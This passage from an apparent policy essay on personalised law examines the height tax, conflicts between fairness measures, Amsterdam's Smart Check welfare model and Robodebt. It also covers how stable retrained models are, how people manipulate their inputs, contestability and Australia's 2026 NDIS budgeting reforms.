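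Height is such a trait. Among 1,738 white American men in their thirties, those over 72 inches tall earned 16 percent more per hour, on average, than those under 70 inches. The model implies that a tall man with an income of $50,000 should pay about $4,500 more tax than a short man with the same income. On average, tall men would pay 7.1 percent of their income, and short men would receive a transfer worth more than 13 percent of theirs. Mankiw and Weinzierl estimate the gain from such a tax at about $24 billion a year for the United States in 2008.

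The result depends only on the correlation between men's height and earnings, not on why tall men earn more. Some economists think that tall teenagers gain self-esteem, while others think that good nutrition and care in early childhood improve both height and cognitive ability.

But the tall man can fairly complain that he earns the same as the short man and pays more tax because other tall men earn well. Mankiw and Weinzierl leave open whether the tax is right, but argue that anyone who rejects it should doubt the theory behind it or explain what the theory leaves out. One possible omission is horizontal equity, the principle that a tax should treat equals equally. The economist Louis Kaplow objects that this principle gives priority to one similarity between people, here their earning ability, without a reason why society should give up large gains for it.

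The height tax is a problem for anyone who agrees with Eidenmueller that welfarism is the best justification for personalised law, because the tax follows from a form of welfarism. A supporter could answer that a better model would use many traits and give height little weight. But taxing a hundred traits would reduce the charge for being tall only by adding charges for the other ninety-nine, and taxpayers could make the same complaint about each.

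Predictive power is therefore not enough to justify a burden. Slow reactions are a better reason for a low speed limit than height is for a high tax, because they are part of the danger that the driver creates. A minimum driving age also burdens careful 15-year-olds because of how others their age would drive, so the contrast isn't absolute. But every driver was once 15, whereas a height tax would keep falling on the same people. Prediction may also be enough to justify giving someone a benefit that burdens others little. Mankiw and Weinzierl suspect that most people would accept a height tax if it left nobody worse off.

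For a long time, governments could dismiss personalised taxes as too much trouble. At the Berlin conference, Stark (2026) pointed out in *Tax Policy in a Society of Singularities* that the falling cost of personalising the law strengthens the conceptual case for such taxes. Governments will then have to decide which facts about taxpayers to ignore, even when those facts are cheap to collect.

### Proxies and past injustice

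A model can disadvantage a group without recording who belongs to it. If most members of an ethnic group live in a few districts, an address can stand in for ethnicity. Mayson thinks rules that aim at a social outcome and rely on big data are likely to affect racial groups differently. Ben-Shahar and Porat reply that no single factor would decide anyone's treatment. *Personalized Law and Equal Protection* also argues that algorithms make it easier to reduce or even eliminate unintended effects on a group.

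Small weights can add up to a gap between groups, though. Suppose a speed limit starts at 60 and falls by 1 for each of ten facts that are true of a driver. If each fact is true of 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, the groups' average limits will be 54 and 56, even though limits vary within each group and each fact accounts for only a tenth of the gap. Whether the gap is unfair depends on whether the facts indicate real danger and why they are more common in one group.

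Using many overlapping facts can also harm individuals. *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2024) describes a formula that Idaho used to set budgets for the care of disabled adults. A record of "other neurological impairment(s)" reduced one kind of budget by $8,095, and a need for help with feeding reduced it by $5,715. The formula treated people with different needs differently, but in some cases it gave less to those who needed more. This probably happened because the inputs were so closely related that the formula could not separate their effects. Such a formula may predict typical budgets well and still give too little to someone whose needs are unusual.

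In *תגובות על הביקורות*, a Hebrew reply to critics of personalised defaults, Porat (2020) agrees with the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that tailoring could lead to discrimination and stereotypes. For example, a default under which mothers leave more to their children than fathers do might suggest that mothers care more. Porat accepts Zarsky's idea of a special body to guard against these risks but thinks critics exaggerate the risks. If an ethnic group is at high risk of a disease, he would still direct warnings to its members and explain why, because the warnings prevent illness. He also expects a sophisticated algorithm to lead to fewer arrests and convictions of Black Americans than the stereotypes that now influence police officers, judges and juries.

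Whether an algorithm would do better depends partly on its data. If police stop one group more often than another, that group's members will have more recorded offences for the same driving. Better measurement, such as a tracking device in every car, could correct this. But injustice can also raise a group's actual risk. If discrimination by employers has left a group with older cars and more night shifts, its members may well have more crashes, and accurate data will show it.

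Ben-Shahar's rule against labelling people dangerous merely because of discrimination seems to forbid a lower speed limit for this group, even though a lower limit would serve the goal of safety. To apply his rule, officials would have to decide how much of someone's risk comes from injustice, which they can't learn from a model trained to predict crashes.

### When two kinds of equality conflict

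Porat distinguishes discrimination from error. He says that some people will get a rule that doesn't suit them, but that every legal system makes mistakes. This answer is reasonable if the mistakes are spread evenly. If they fall more heavily on one group, its members have a complaint about equality as well as accuracy, and lawmakers must decide which mistakes to compare.

Suppose a city uses a model to flag welfare applications for investigation, and two groups each submit 1,000 applications. The groups have different base rates, meaning that different shares of their applications contain a serious error. In each group, the model flags 80 percent of the applications with a serious error, and 80 percent of its flags are correct.

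| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with an error | 500 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 400 | 160 |
| Applications flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Mistaken flags | 100 | 40 |
| Applications without an error | 500 | 800 |
| Chance of a mistaken flag for an applicant who made no error | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but an applicant in group A who made no error is four times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B.

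The city could make these chances equal by flagging another 120 error-free applications from group B. That would raise B's rate to 20 percent, but only half of B's flags would be right. It could instead lower A's rate to 5 percent and keep 80 percent of the flags right, but the model would catch only 100 of the 500 errors in group A, compared with 160 of 200 in B.

Better settings can't remove the conflict. If a share *p* of applications contain an error, the model catches a share *s* of them, and a share *v* of its flags are right, then an applicant who made no error has this chance of a mistaken flag:

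*p*/(1 − *p*) × *s* × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If *s* and *v* are the same for two groups with different base rates, the chance must differ, unless the model's flags are always right or it catches nothing. More accurate predictions can shrink the gap, but until they are perfect, someone has to decide which kind of equality to give up.

A uniform rule also involves a choice. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every welfare applicant at home. Applicants who had made no error were therefore equally likely to be visited whatever their group, but all of them had to undergo a visit.

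### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, so a mistaken flag can harm the applicant. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted experts, tested for bias and chose a type of model whose predictions people can follow. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and how many addresses they had on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes.

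The first version still treated groups differently. The city let investigative journalists test the model, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were mistaken | 39.6% | 33.3% |
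| Mistaken flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Mistaken flags as a share of applicants who gave no cause for investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of these measures suggest that the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, but the share of flags that were mistaken suggests that it was harder on Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of Dutch ones gave cause for investigation, and this difference meant that the measures were bound to conflict. The difference itself may not have been real, because the model learned from past investigators' decisions, which the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation.

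The city decided to equalise the share of applicants in each group who were mistakenly flagged, so that the groups would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It retrained the model, giving more weight to Western applicants who had given cause for investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not. In tests, this removed most of the gap in that share. But the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were mistaken grew. The disadvantage of full-time parents, which the city hadn't tried to correct, also grew.

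A council of welfare recipients and their advocates wanted the city to stop, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead and ran the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in the summer of 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city stopped the pilot that November, having spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consulting firm. It shelved the whole project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

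This doesn't show that human judgement is fairer, because the city's own tests had found that caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. The city still went back to relying on them. Ben-Shahar and Porat could fairly say that the model at least made the bias easy to measure, but measuring it didn't enable the city to remove it. A new bias also didn't appear until the model was handling real cases. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened, and argues for addressing its deeper causes.

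Rotterdam took less care with a welfare scoring system that it no longer uses. The system scored recipients on things like their mental health history, relationships and languages, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. The city confirmed that it had never tested whether the system flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the system's bias fell most heavily on migrant mothers in deprived areas. They argue that the city could have spotted the problem beforehand by examining the system's categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy.

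Both cities used their models to choose whom to investigate. A biased model that set people's duties or benefits would affect everyone it covered, including people no official ever investigated.

### What strong buyers do for weak ones

Hellgardt argues that uniform consumer protection has a hidden benefit because it pools experienced and vulnerable buyers. Experienced buyers must accept protection they don't need, and sellers then offer everyone average terms at an average price. If the law let experienced buyers leave the pool, vulnerable buyers would have to pay more or accept weaker rights, which Hellgardt calls redistribution from the bottom up.

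For example, a right to return goods might cost a shop $2 for each experienced buyer and $10 for each vulnerable one. With equal numbers of each, the shop adds $6 to every price, so experienced buyers pay $4 more than they cost and vulnerable buyers pay $4 less. If experienced buyers lose the right and the shop can charge each group separately, experienced buyers pay nothing extra and vulnerable buyers pay the full $10. The state could compensate the vulnerable buyers through taxes and benefits, but Hellgardt objects that this would turn customers into recipients of charity.

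Porat answers that tailoring the right does not have to end the subsidy if everyone still pays the same price. In this example, the shop would add $5 to each price. Vulnerable buyers would pay $5 for a right that costs $10, and experienced buyers would pay $5 without getting the right, so the subsidy would grow from $4 to $5. Porat also points out that a uniform right can help the wrong people, because the poor subsidise the rich if careful shoppers are poor and careless ones are rich.

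This reply works only if the state can stop shops from charging different prices or avoiding customers who cost more to serve. Tailoring makes both easier, because a shop that must know each customer's rights also learns which customers cost it more. Porat doubts that cross-subsidies are justified when the state can protect vulnerable buyers without them, and in other work he has also proposed tailoring prices.

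Goanta raises a different problem in *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability*, another paper from the Berlin conference. Online platforms often create vulnerability themselves, through profiling and manipulative design, so even well-informed buyers can be vulnerable. Goanta thinks that if the law responds by treating everyone as vulnerable in some situation, this focus on individuals could crowd out measures for children, people with addictions and others who always need more protection. The EU's general standard of the "average consumer" might be a more practical starting point, since the EU's Court of Justice has already lowered the level of care it expects of this hypothetical person.

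### Barred from buying alcohol at 25

Hellgardt also worries about public humiliation. A 25-year-old who can't buy alcohol, or who needs a parent's consent for every contract, might soon become socially isolated. Others might restrict their own behaviour for fear of ending up in the same position. A 17-year-old whom a shop turns away has less reason to feel degraded, because the age limit applies to everyone his age.

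Ben-Shahar and Porat could answer that the state need not publish the reasons. Porat proposes that a seller learn only which default rule applies to a customer, not the profile behind it. This might work for a contract term, but it would do little for the 25-year-old, whose friends would see the refusal and guess at the reason. The state already imposes some individual restrictions, such as driving bans, but usually because of something the person has done. A ban based on a prediction would be harder to accept, particularly if the person had never caused trouble.

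The remaining objection is that people may need to share rules to be equals at all. Busch and Hellgardt argue that the law's blindness to most facts about people protects freedom as well as equality, because it leaves them some privacy. *The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024) argues that uniform rules can protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect, while personalised ones undercut legal activism. One reason may be that a majority living under the same rule as a minority will want the rule to be tolerable.

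Porat doubts that different terms would weaken solidarity among consumers. He says that people are no less united for wearing different shoe sizes, and that solidarity usually forms around values. But unlike a shoe size, a right to return goods may have to be defended against a government or a lobby, and consumers who all have the same right share an interest in keeping it. Taxpayers who owe different amounts can still campaign together to change tax rates, because the rates are public. Two drivers with personal speed limits of 43 and 58 could do the same only if the state published the weights used to set both limits.

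## Whether people can know the rules and plan around them

Published weights would also help those two drivers plan. Someone offered a job 60 miles away would want to know whether the drive will take an hour, at a limit of 60 mph, or an hour and twenty minutes, at 45 mph. They would need to know today's limit and have some idea of next year's. Other people on the road may need to know the driver's limit too.

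### Knowing your own rule before you act

Until 1998, some highways in Montana had no numerical speed limit, and drivers had to keep to a speed that was "reasonable and proper" for the conditions. A court then overturned a driver's speeding conviction because the law was too vague. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers (2021), in *To Thine Own Self Be True?*, imagine the opposite extreme, a speed limit that depends on seventeen variables, including the driver's reaction times and the density of animals in the area. The limit would be exact, but no driver could work it out at the wheel. If the car calculated and displayed it, the limit would be clear.

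Casey and Niblett favour microdirectives partly because drivers would get the command before they acted, instead of waiting for a court to apply a vague standard. This helps with decisions such as how fast to take the next bend. It helps less when a driver is choosing a job, because they get the command only months later, when they are already in the car.

Endicott and Yeung accept that a "legal satnav" would make people's legal position clearer to them than ever before and prevent many disputes over how a general rule applies to a particular case. It could also be used to give advice, for example by predicting whether a tribunal would treat an Uber driver as an employee. They object to the state making such predictions binding.

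Knowing the current command is less useful than knowing the rule behind it. A driver who knows that the limit on a road is always 60 can plan next month's journeys. If an app sets the limit and shows only today's figure, the driver can't do this unless the app also answers hypothetical questions, such as what the limit would be after a move to night shifts.

Casey and Niblett would sometimes delay telling people the rules that apply to them. A tax authority, for example, could commit itself to a rule in advance but reveal it only after taxpayers had acted, so that nobody could search it for loopholes. The commitment would stop officials from changing the rule afterwards, but taxpayers would be as uncertain as under a vague standard.

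### Knowing next year's rule

A person's rule may change for a good reason, such as failing eyesight, or because the state has retrained the model on new data. *Unstable Personalized Law* (Gillis, 2024) shows that small changes in the training data can give the same borrower a different credit risk score, even when the model's overall accuracy stays stable. A legal rule based on that score would change too. This is predictive multiplicity over time, where successive models give the same person different predictions.

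In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) measured how large these changes can be. They trained several types of model 100 times each on different samples of simulated data, then compared the estimates for the same 10,000 people. The types were about equally accurate, and retraining hardly changed their accuracy. The table shows the results for people whose true risk was between 50 and 60 percent, close to the 53 percent cut-off for a decision. Logistic regression is a simple statistical method, and the neural network had about 34,000 adjustable numbers.

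| Model | Training records | Typical spread of one person's estimates | Pairs of models that disagreed about the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 500 | 26 points | 31% |
| Neural network | 500 | 49 points | 40% |
| Logistic regression | 5,000 | 8 points | 12% |
| Neural network | 5,000 | 15 points | 17% |

(The spread is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the estimates.)

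Part of the neural network's instability came from random choices during training. Even when it was trained on the same 5,000 records each time, its estimates for these people varied by almost 10 points. Logistic regression with a standard fitting method gave identical estimates. A state could make the network repeatable by always using the same random choices, but some people's rules would still depend on those choices. Miller and Blume recommend the simpler model when its accuracy is comparable.

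If a state retrained the network every year on a fresh sample of 5,000 drivers, a driver near the cut-off would change category about 1.7 times in ten updates without doing anything differently. A real system would probably have more data and keep much of it from year to year, so changes should be rarer. People far from the cut-off would rarely change category, since models trained on 5,000 records practically never disagreed about anyone whose true risk was below 30 percent or above 70 percent.

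Legislatures also sometimes upset people's plans when they change general rules, but they normally announce the change, and everyone it affects can see it and object together. A model update could change thousands of people's duties without anyone voting for those changes. Freezing the model for several years would prevent this, but its predictions would become increasingly outdated.

### Knowing what other people must do

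Even if a driver's own speed limit is clear and stable, other drivers don't know what it is. Hellgardt argues that a motorway where every driver had a different limit would be less safe, because nobody could tell whether another driver was breaking the law. The law would no longer help drivers anticipate each other's behaviour.

He gives no accident figures, but the problem is easy to see when someone crosses a street on foot. A car 100 metres away reaches a pedestrian in about seven and a half seconds at 30 miles per hour and about five at 45. When every car has the same limit, the pedestrian has some idea of an approaching car's likely speed. With personal limits, the pedestrian would have to judge each car separately.

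Different speed limits for different drivers can work when other people can see the reason for them. Montana sets lower limits for heavy trucks, which anyone can recognise, and learner drivers in Britain display a plate on the car. But other people can't see that a driver has slow reactions, and a plate disclosing this might cause the public humiliation that Hellgardt fears. Cars could send their limits to one another electronically, though this wouldn't help pedestrians.

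Endicott and Yeung point out that coordination doesn't always require uniformity, and that machine learning can be very good at coordinating many things at once. Smart traffic lights give different drivers different commands, but the system chooses those commands together, so a green light in one direction comes with a red light in the other. A personal speed limit calculated from one driver's data isn't coordinated with other drivers' limits in this way.

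The strength of this objection depends heavily on the type of rule. A seller needs to know how long a buyer has to withdraw from a purchase, but has time to look it up. Hardly anyone needs to know which medical warnings a stranger receives.

### Changing the facts to get a better rule

Once people know which facts affect their rule, some will try to change or hide those facts. Barry and colleagues give the example of a liver patient who drank to move up the transplant queue. They think such behaviour will prevent personalised law from fitting people as closely as its supporters expect.

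The simplest way to get a more favorable rule is to give false information. If the state gave kidneys to the patients likely to live longest after a transplant, a candidate might conceal a family history of serious illness. Honest answers can also be wrong. Robert Citron, the treasurer of Orange County, California, dismissed warnings about his investments in derivatives, which led to the largest municipal bankruptcy in American history at the time. He would have lost his legal protections under a law that removed them from investors who considered themselves sophisticated.

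The state could look at behaviour instead, but people can fake that too. Suppose a piano teacher charges $50 a lesson and won't teach for less than $35 after tax. At a tax rate of 40 percent she would keep only $30, so she wouldn't teach and the state would collect nothing. A personal rate of 20 percent would leave her $40 and bring in $10. Other teachers might then turn down lessons to persuade the state that high taxes discourage them too. They, their students and the state would all be worse off in the meantime, even if the model detected the pretence.

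Some people can afford better evidence than others. American students with certain disabilities get extra time in exams, and Barry and colleagues cite reports of families paying between $3,000 and $10,000 for the evaluations used to qualify. Some students without a disability use these evaluations to get extra time.

Porat and Strahilevitz reply that a false pattern of behaviour is expensive and gets harder to keep up over time. This should deter many people, but those who try anyway will bear the expense. Other people can also distort the data, and more easily. A doctor who thinks every patient deserves the better type of artificial hip could skew all their records.

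Keeping the formula secret would make it harder to manipulate, but also harder for people to plan around. An app that answered hypothetical questions would help someone considering night shifts, but a company could send it thousands of questions to work out the formula. Even if the formula were secret, people could still guess what it rewards. Barry and colleagues imagine a keen rock climber who doesn't trust the system to detect how active she is, so she buys a fitness tracker and registers for a marathon, although she would have got the better artificial joint anyway.

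People can also make real changes that leave society worse off. Suppose cleaning up a factory's pollution is worth $500,000 to society, and a company can choose between two designs:

| Design | Cost to build | Cost to clean up | Cost to the company if the law requires only worthwhile clean-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to clean | $1 million | $300,000 | $1.3 million |
| Hard to clean | $1.1 million | $900,000 | $1.1 million |

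The tailored law excuses the second factory because cleaning it up would cost more than the cleanup is worth. So the company builds that one and saves $200,000, while society loses $300,000 overall. If every factory had to clean up, the company would choose the first design. The tailored law works well for existing factories, but it encourages companies to build new ones that are worse for society.

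### A buyer who learns too much

Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021), in *Manipulation*, recognise that personalised rules can discourage people from acquiring skills. For example, a driver might avoid learning to use a safety device because they would then owe more care. Giving legal protection to those who need it most can have the same effect.

Suppose a state lets buyers cancel purchases if a model predicts that they will make at least three bad purchases a year. Each bad purchase costs $100, and the right to cancel lets a buyer undo half of them. One buyer makes four bad purchases a year. If she spends time learning about contracts and prices, she will make only two, but the model's prediction will then fall below three and she will lose the right.

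| Buyer's position | Mistakes | Mistakes undone | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning, with the right | 4 | 2 | $200 |
| After learning, if she kept the right | 2 | 1 | $100 |
| After learning, without the right | 2 | 0 | $200 |

If everyone had the right, learning would save her $100 a year. Under the tailored rule it saves her nothing, so even $30 worth of effort would be wasted. If she could learn enough to make only one mistake a year, she would lose $100, and learning would be worthwhile even without the right. The tailored rule therefore most discourages people who can improve only a little, who may well be the people it is meant to help.

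### Forecasts that change what they predict

If the buyer decides not to learn, she will make four mistakes next year, as the model predicted. The state's records will show that the model was accurate and that she still needs protection, but not that she would have learned if everyone had had the same right.

Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction, meaning that people's responses to a forecast, or to a rule based on it, change the outcome being forecast. Those responses can make the forecast come true, as with the buyer's forecast, or make it false.

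Suppose 12 percent of a group of drivers crash each year with a speed limit of 60, but only 3 percent with a limit of 30. The state imposes the lower limit on any group with a predicted crash rate above 6 percent. The first model predicts 12 percent, so the drivers get a limit of 30 and only 3 percent of them crash. A model retrained on that year's records predicts 3 percent, so the limit goes back up to 60. The next year 12 percent crash, and the cycle starts again.

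Retraining doesn't always produce a cycle. If people respond only slightly to each change, the predictions may stabilize. But a stable prediction doesn't necessarily mean the rule is good, since the buyer's prediction is perfectly stable.

The state could avoid the cycle by predicting the drivers' risk at each possible speed, which it needs to do anyway to weigh safety against travel time. That requires records of similar drivers at different speeds, which will become rarer once everyone keeps to a personal limit. Varying some limits at random would provide the missing evidence, but officials might struggle to justify this to a driver who had to go more slowly for an experiment.

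### What the remedies give up

A legal system is incentive-compatible if nobody can gain by misreporting, pretending or changing in ways that lawmakers don't want. Barry and colleagues think lawmakers will usually have to choose between incentive compatibility and rules that fit each person as closely as possible. Lawmakers could punish manipulation, but they often couldn't tell why someone had acted. Other remedies make manipulation less rewarding, and some would also make rules more predictable.

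One way to limit manipulation is to tailor rules only to traits that people can't easily change, such as age or sex. But this ignores much of what makes tailoring useful, including skill. In the earlier inheritance example, a default that differed by sex did only slightly better than the best uniform rule. Relying on fixed traits also doesn't answer the tall taxpayer's complaint.

A cap limits how much worse someone's rule can become when their data change. If the buyer could still undo a quarter of her mistakes after learning, she would lose $150 a year instead of $200, so $30 worth of effort to learn would be worthwhile. But sellers would have to keep protecting someone who needed it less.

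Two years' notice before she lost the right would have a similar effect, because she would save $100 in each of those years. It would also give people time to adjust their plans. But the state would be using an old assessment throughout the notice period. That may be acceptable for a consumer right, but a driver whose eyesight is failing shouldn't keep a speed limit of 60 for another two years.

Coarse bands, such as the high, medium and low ages for buying alcohol that Ben-Shahar mentions on a University of Oxford law blog, may give up the least. Small changes in a person's data usually don't change their band, so most people would gain little from manipulating their data and have little to fear from retraining. The loss of precision can also be small. In the earlier model of drivers' care, if riskiness is spread evenly across the population and the state measures it correctly, three equal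 bands achieve eight-ninths of the full benefit of precision, and two achieve three-quarters.

The difficulty is at the edges of the bands, where a tiny change can move someone from one band to another. People gain most from manipulation at these edges, and Miller and Blume found that their models' decisions were least stable there. The state could reduce the instability by leaving people in their current band unless a new estimate was clearly over the line. Some drivers would then stay in the wrong band for longer, but fewer would get a new speed limit just because the state had retrained its model.

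## Whether people can get reasons and win an appeal

A driver whose speed limit drops from 60 to 45 after the state retrains its model will want to know why, and may want the old limit back. Contestability is a person's ability to learn the reasons for a decision, challenge it and have it changed. A right to appeal every personal rule would help only if the driver could find out what went wrong and somebody had the power to fix it.

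### Four complaints

The driver might have any of four complaints, which need different information and different remedies.

| Complaint | Example | What the driver needs to know | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data are wrong | The record includes a brother's crashes | What the state has on file, and where it came from | Correct the record and run the model again |
| The model is wrong | It overestimates the risk of people who work nights | What the model counts, and how often it errs for similar drivers | Change this driver's limit, repair the model and redo the other limits |
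| The objective is wrong | It gives too little weight to travel time | The goal, the weights and who chose them | New legislation, or a court ruling that the law forbids the objective |
| The model should not decide this case | The driver uses hand controls that hardly anyone in the data had | That a machine decided, and which cases it must pass to a person | A new decision by an official who is free to depart from the model |

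Suppose a limit of 30 under the earlier formula was based partly on the brother's crashes. If removing them halved the driver's estimated riskiness, the limit would rise to about 38. The driver would need to see the record and the new result, but wouldn't need to understand the model.

A faulty model is much harder to spot, because a driver can't tell from their own limit whether the model is reliable. Checking that takes error rates for many drivers and usually an expert with access to the system. Winning an appeal also leaves the fault in place for everyone else. If a model gives 10,000 people a worse result than they should have, and one in twenty appeals and wins, 9,500 still have the wrong result.

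Complaints about the objective usually belong with the legislature. An appeals officer who thinks travel time deserves more weight can't choose new weights for one driver without abandoning the rule. A court can step in if the constitution or another law forbids the objective.

Some cases don't suit a model at all. Smuha cites a Belgian rule that lets migrants apply for a residence permit if "exceptional circumstances" justify it. Lawmakers chose a vague phrase so that officials could respond to situations nobody had foreseen, but a programmer has to decide in advance what counts as exceptional. In another of Smuha's examples, an authority rejected someone's claim for protection from armed conflict because casualties in the area were low relative to its population. No algorithm was involved, but the EU's Court of Justice warned that such a numerical test could deprive people of protection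 they need. Cen and Raghavan's right to be an exception would let people make this kind of complaint.

People often won't know what kind of complaint they have. Someone whose care budget is too small sees only the total and can't tell whether the cause was a typing error, a bad formula or a minister's decision to spend less.

### Nobody to compare with

People often begin a legal challenge by pointing to someone in the same position who got a better result. A woman who suspects unequal pay looks for a man doing the same job. If everyone on a street loses their parking permit, they can share a lawyer. Tailoring makes it harder both to compare cases and to act together. A driver with a speed limit of 43 gains little by pointing to a neighbour with a limit of 58, because the state can always name some difference between them. The driver also has no obvious way to find others affected by the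 same fault.

*The Political Economy of Personalized Law* argues that personalisation undermines the social enforcement of rights and makes bad laws difficult to remove. For example, if every buyer has 14 days to return goods, a friend or another customer can tell that a shop is wrong to refuse a return on the tenth day. If each buyer has a different period, hardly anyone besides the buyer and the shop would know that the refusal was wrong.

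Statistics can replace some of what people could once see for themselves. Suppose speed limits have a standard deviation of 10 mph within each of two groups, and a fault in the model makes one group's limits 2 mph too low. The limits of two drivers, one from each group, would differ by at least 10 mph about half the time even without the fault, so the drivers could not notice it. But the average limits for 1,000 drivers from each group would differ by more than 1 mph by chance only about one time in 40, so a gap of 2 mph would stand out. The state has the records to make this comparison, but others can make it only if the state publishes the data or gives them access, as Amsterdam did when it let journalists test its welfare model.

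Tailoring doesn't entirely remove the affected class, because everyone whose rule comes from the same model has that model in common. But it is hard to prove that the model is at fault.

### Idaho's formula and Robodebt

Disabled adults in Idaho proved this about the state's care-budget formula in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which they brought after some budgets suddenly fell. Idaho at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A federal court let about 4,000 people sue as a class, even though their budgets differed, because the same formula had produced every budget.

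Once experts could examine the formula, its faults were plain. It gave smaller budgets to some people with greater needs, which no claimant could have shown from their own file. The state had also thrown out about two-thirds of its records because of errors before building the formula. In 2016 the court held that the system violated the constitutional right to due process, which requires the state to use fair procedures before it takes away a benefit. It ordered Idaho to repair the formula, test it regularly and improve its notices and appeals.

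Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when people win their appeals separately. From 2015 to 2019, the government used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It often divided a person's yearly income evenly across the year. Someone might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Averaging their correct yearly income would give $1,000 for every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing, so it could produce a debt that didn't exist. People then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

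Tribunal members ruled in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, the rulings weren't published, and the scheme continued for more than two years. It ended only after a test case in the Federal Court, and in 2020 the government agreed to repay $721 million. A royal commission later called the scheme "crude and cruel". A bad model can run for years if the appeal system corrects individual results but doesn't require anyone to check other cases for the same error.

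### How Australia will set disability budgets

Australia is preparing to use a standard method to set budgets for several hundred thousand disabled people. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities and costs over $50 billion a year. According to the National Disability Insurance Agency's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026), Parliament passed a law amending the scheme on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day. The Federal Register of Legislation's entry for the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) lists it as Act No. 66 of 2026 and in force.

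A 2024 law provided for the new method, and the 2026 Act changes some details. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, explains how the method should work. An agency assessor will interview each person about their daily life. The core of the interview will use a modified version of the I-CAN questionnaire, which records how often the person needs support, and how much, in 12 areas such as mobility, communication and self-care. Another questionnaire will cover the person's home, work, family help and equipment. Some people will also have one or more of 23 targeted assessments for needs such as home modifications or behaviour support. A set of rules will then translate this information into the types of support that the scheme can fund.

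The agency will then calculate a budget across 18 categories of support. It will use quotes for some categories, and set amounts or an estimate of the hours needed for others. It may adjust the budget for someone in a remote area. The amounts for eight categories will go into a flexible budget, which people can mostly spend on the supports they choose. Money for the other ten is for stated purposes, such as a wheelchair or a bathroom conversion. Adults will start moving to the new system in April 2027, and the government expects to finish the transition by December 2030.

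In an invented example, an assessment finds that someone needs 20 hours of help a week and the rules pay $65 an hour, so a year's help comes to $67,600. If the published rules are this simple, they will be a granular norm and people will be able to check their own budgets. But the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing hasn't yet published the calculations, which it promises for later in 2026, after more testing. Its *NDIS Rules public consultation on new framework planning*, which had 1,518 respondents, reports a strong desire for more information about the assessment and the budget rules.

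The questionnaire's validity is also disputed. The consultation paper describes the method as "independently validated". Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, reports that it has been neither properly validated nor independently reviewed, citing an anonymous tip and a researcher's submission to the Senate. Those sources are thin evidence, but evidence for an earlier version of I-CAN wouldn't settle the dispute either, because the National Disability Insurance Agency has modified it. The agency's *Quarterly Report* (2026) states that it has completed more than 3,000 simulated assessments. Publishing how often two assessors reached the same result for the same person, broken down by type of disability, would answer much of the criticism.

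### What a computer may decide

The new law lets the agency's chief executive arrange for computers to make certain decisions. Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) says that these are mainly decisions about claims and payments, and about how to group supports under the existing type of plan. The agency processes over 660,000 claims a day, which it couldn't do by hand. The law doesn't list the new assessments and budgets among these decisions. According to the memorandum, computers are expected at least to help officials with them, and the minister can add them to the list by an instrument that Parliament can reject.

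The law also covers decisions that involve discretion or judgement. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), three experts at the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, found this radical in their submission to the Senate inquiry, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*. They say that to their knowledge no Australian law had explicitly allowed such decisions to be automated before. They argue that these decisions are generally ill suited to automation, particularly when they affect people whose needs don't fit neatly into categories.

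A computer can take such a decision only after the chief executive publishes an instrument that sets out objective circumstances and the result that always follows from them. For instance, the computer might approve an item if it costs less than a certain amount, is on an approved list and fits the person's plan. A person decides any case outside the listed circumstances. This is closer to a set of general rules than to a model that assesses each claimant individually. After the Senate inquiry heard concerns about transparency, the government added a requirement to publish each instrument seven days before making it.

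Brennan and colleagues also noted that every example in the original memorandum was a rejected claim. The revised memorandum includes the automatic approval above, but it says computers are still expected to reject claims that arrive late or exceed a plan's funding. Where the law already requires a notice of a decision, the notice must say if a computer made it. But the decision remains valid if the agency omits this, or if the chief executive fails to take reasonable steps to ensure the system acts lawfully. Courts can still review the decision itself.

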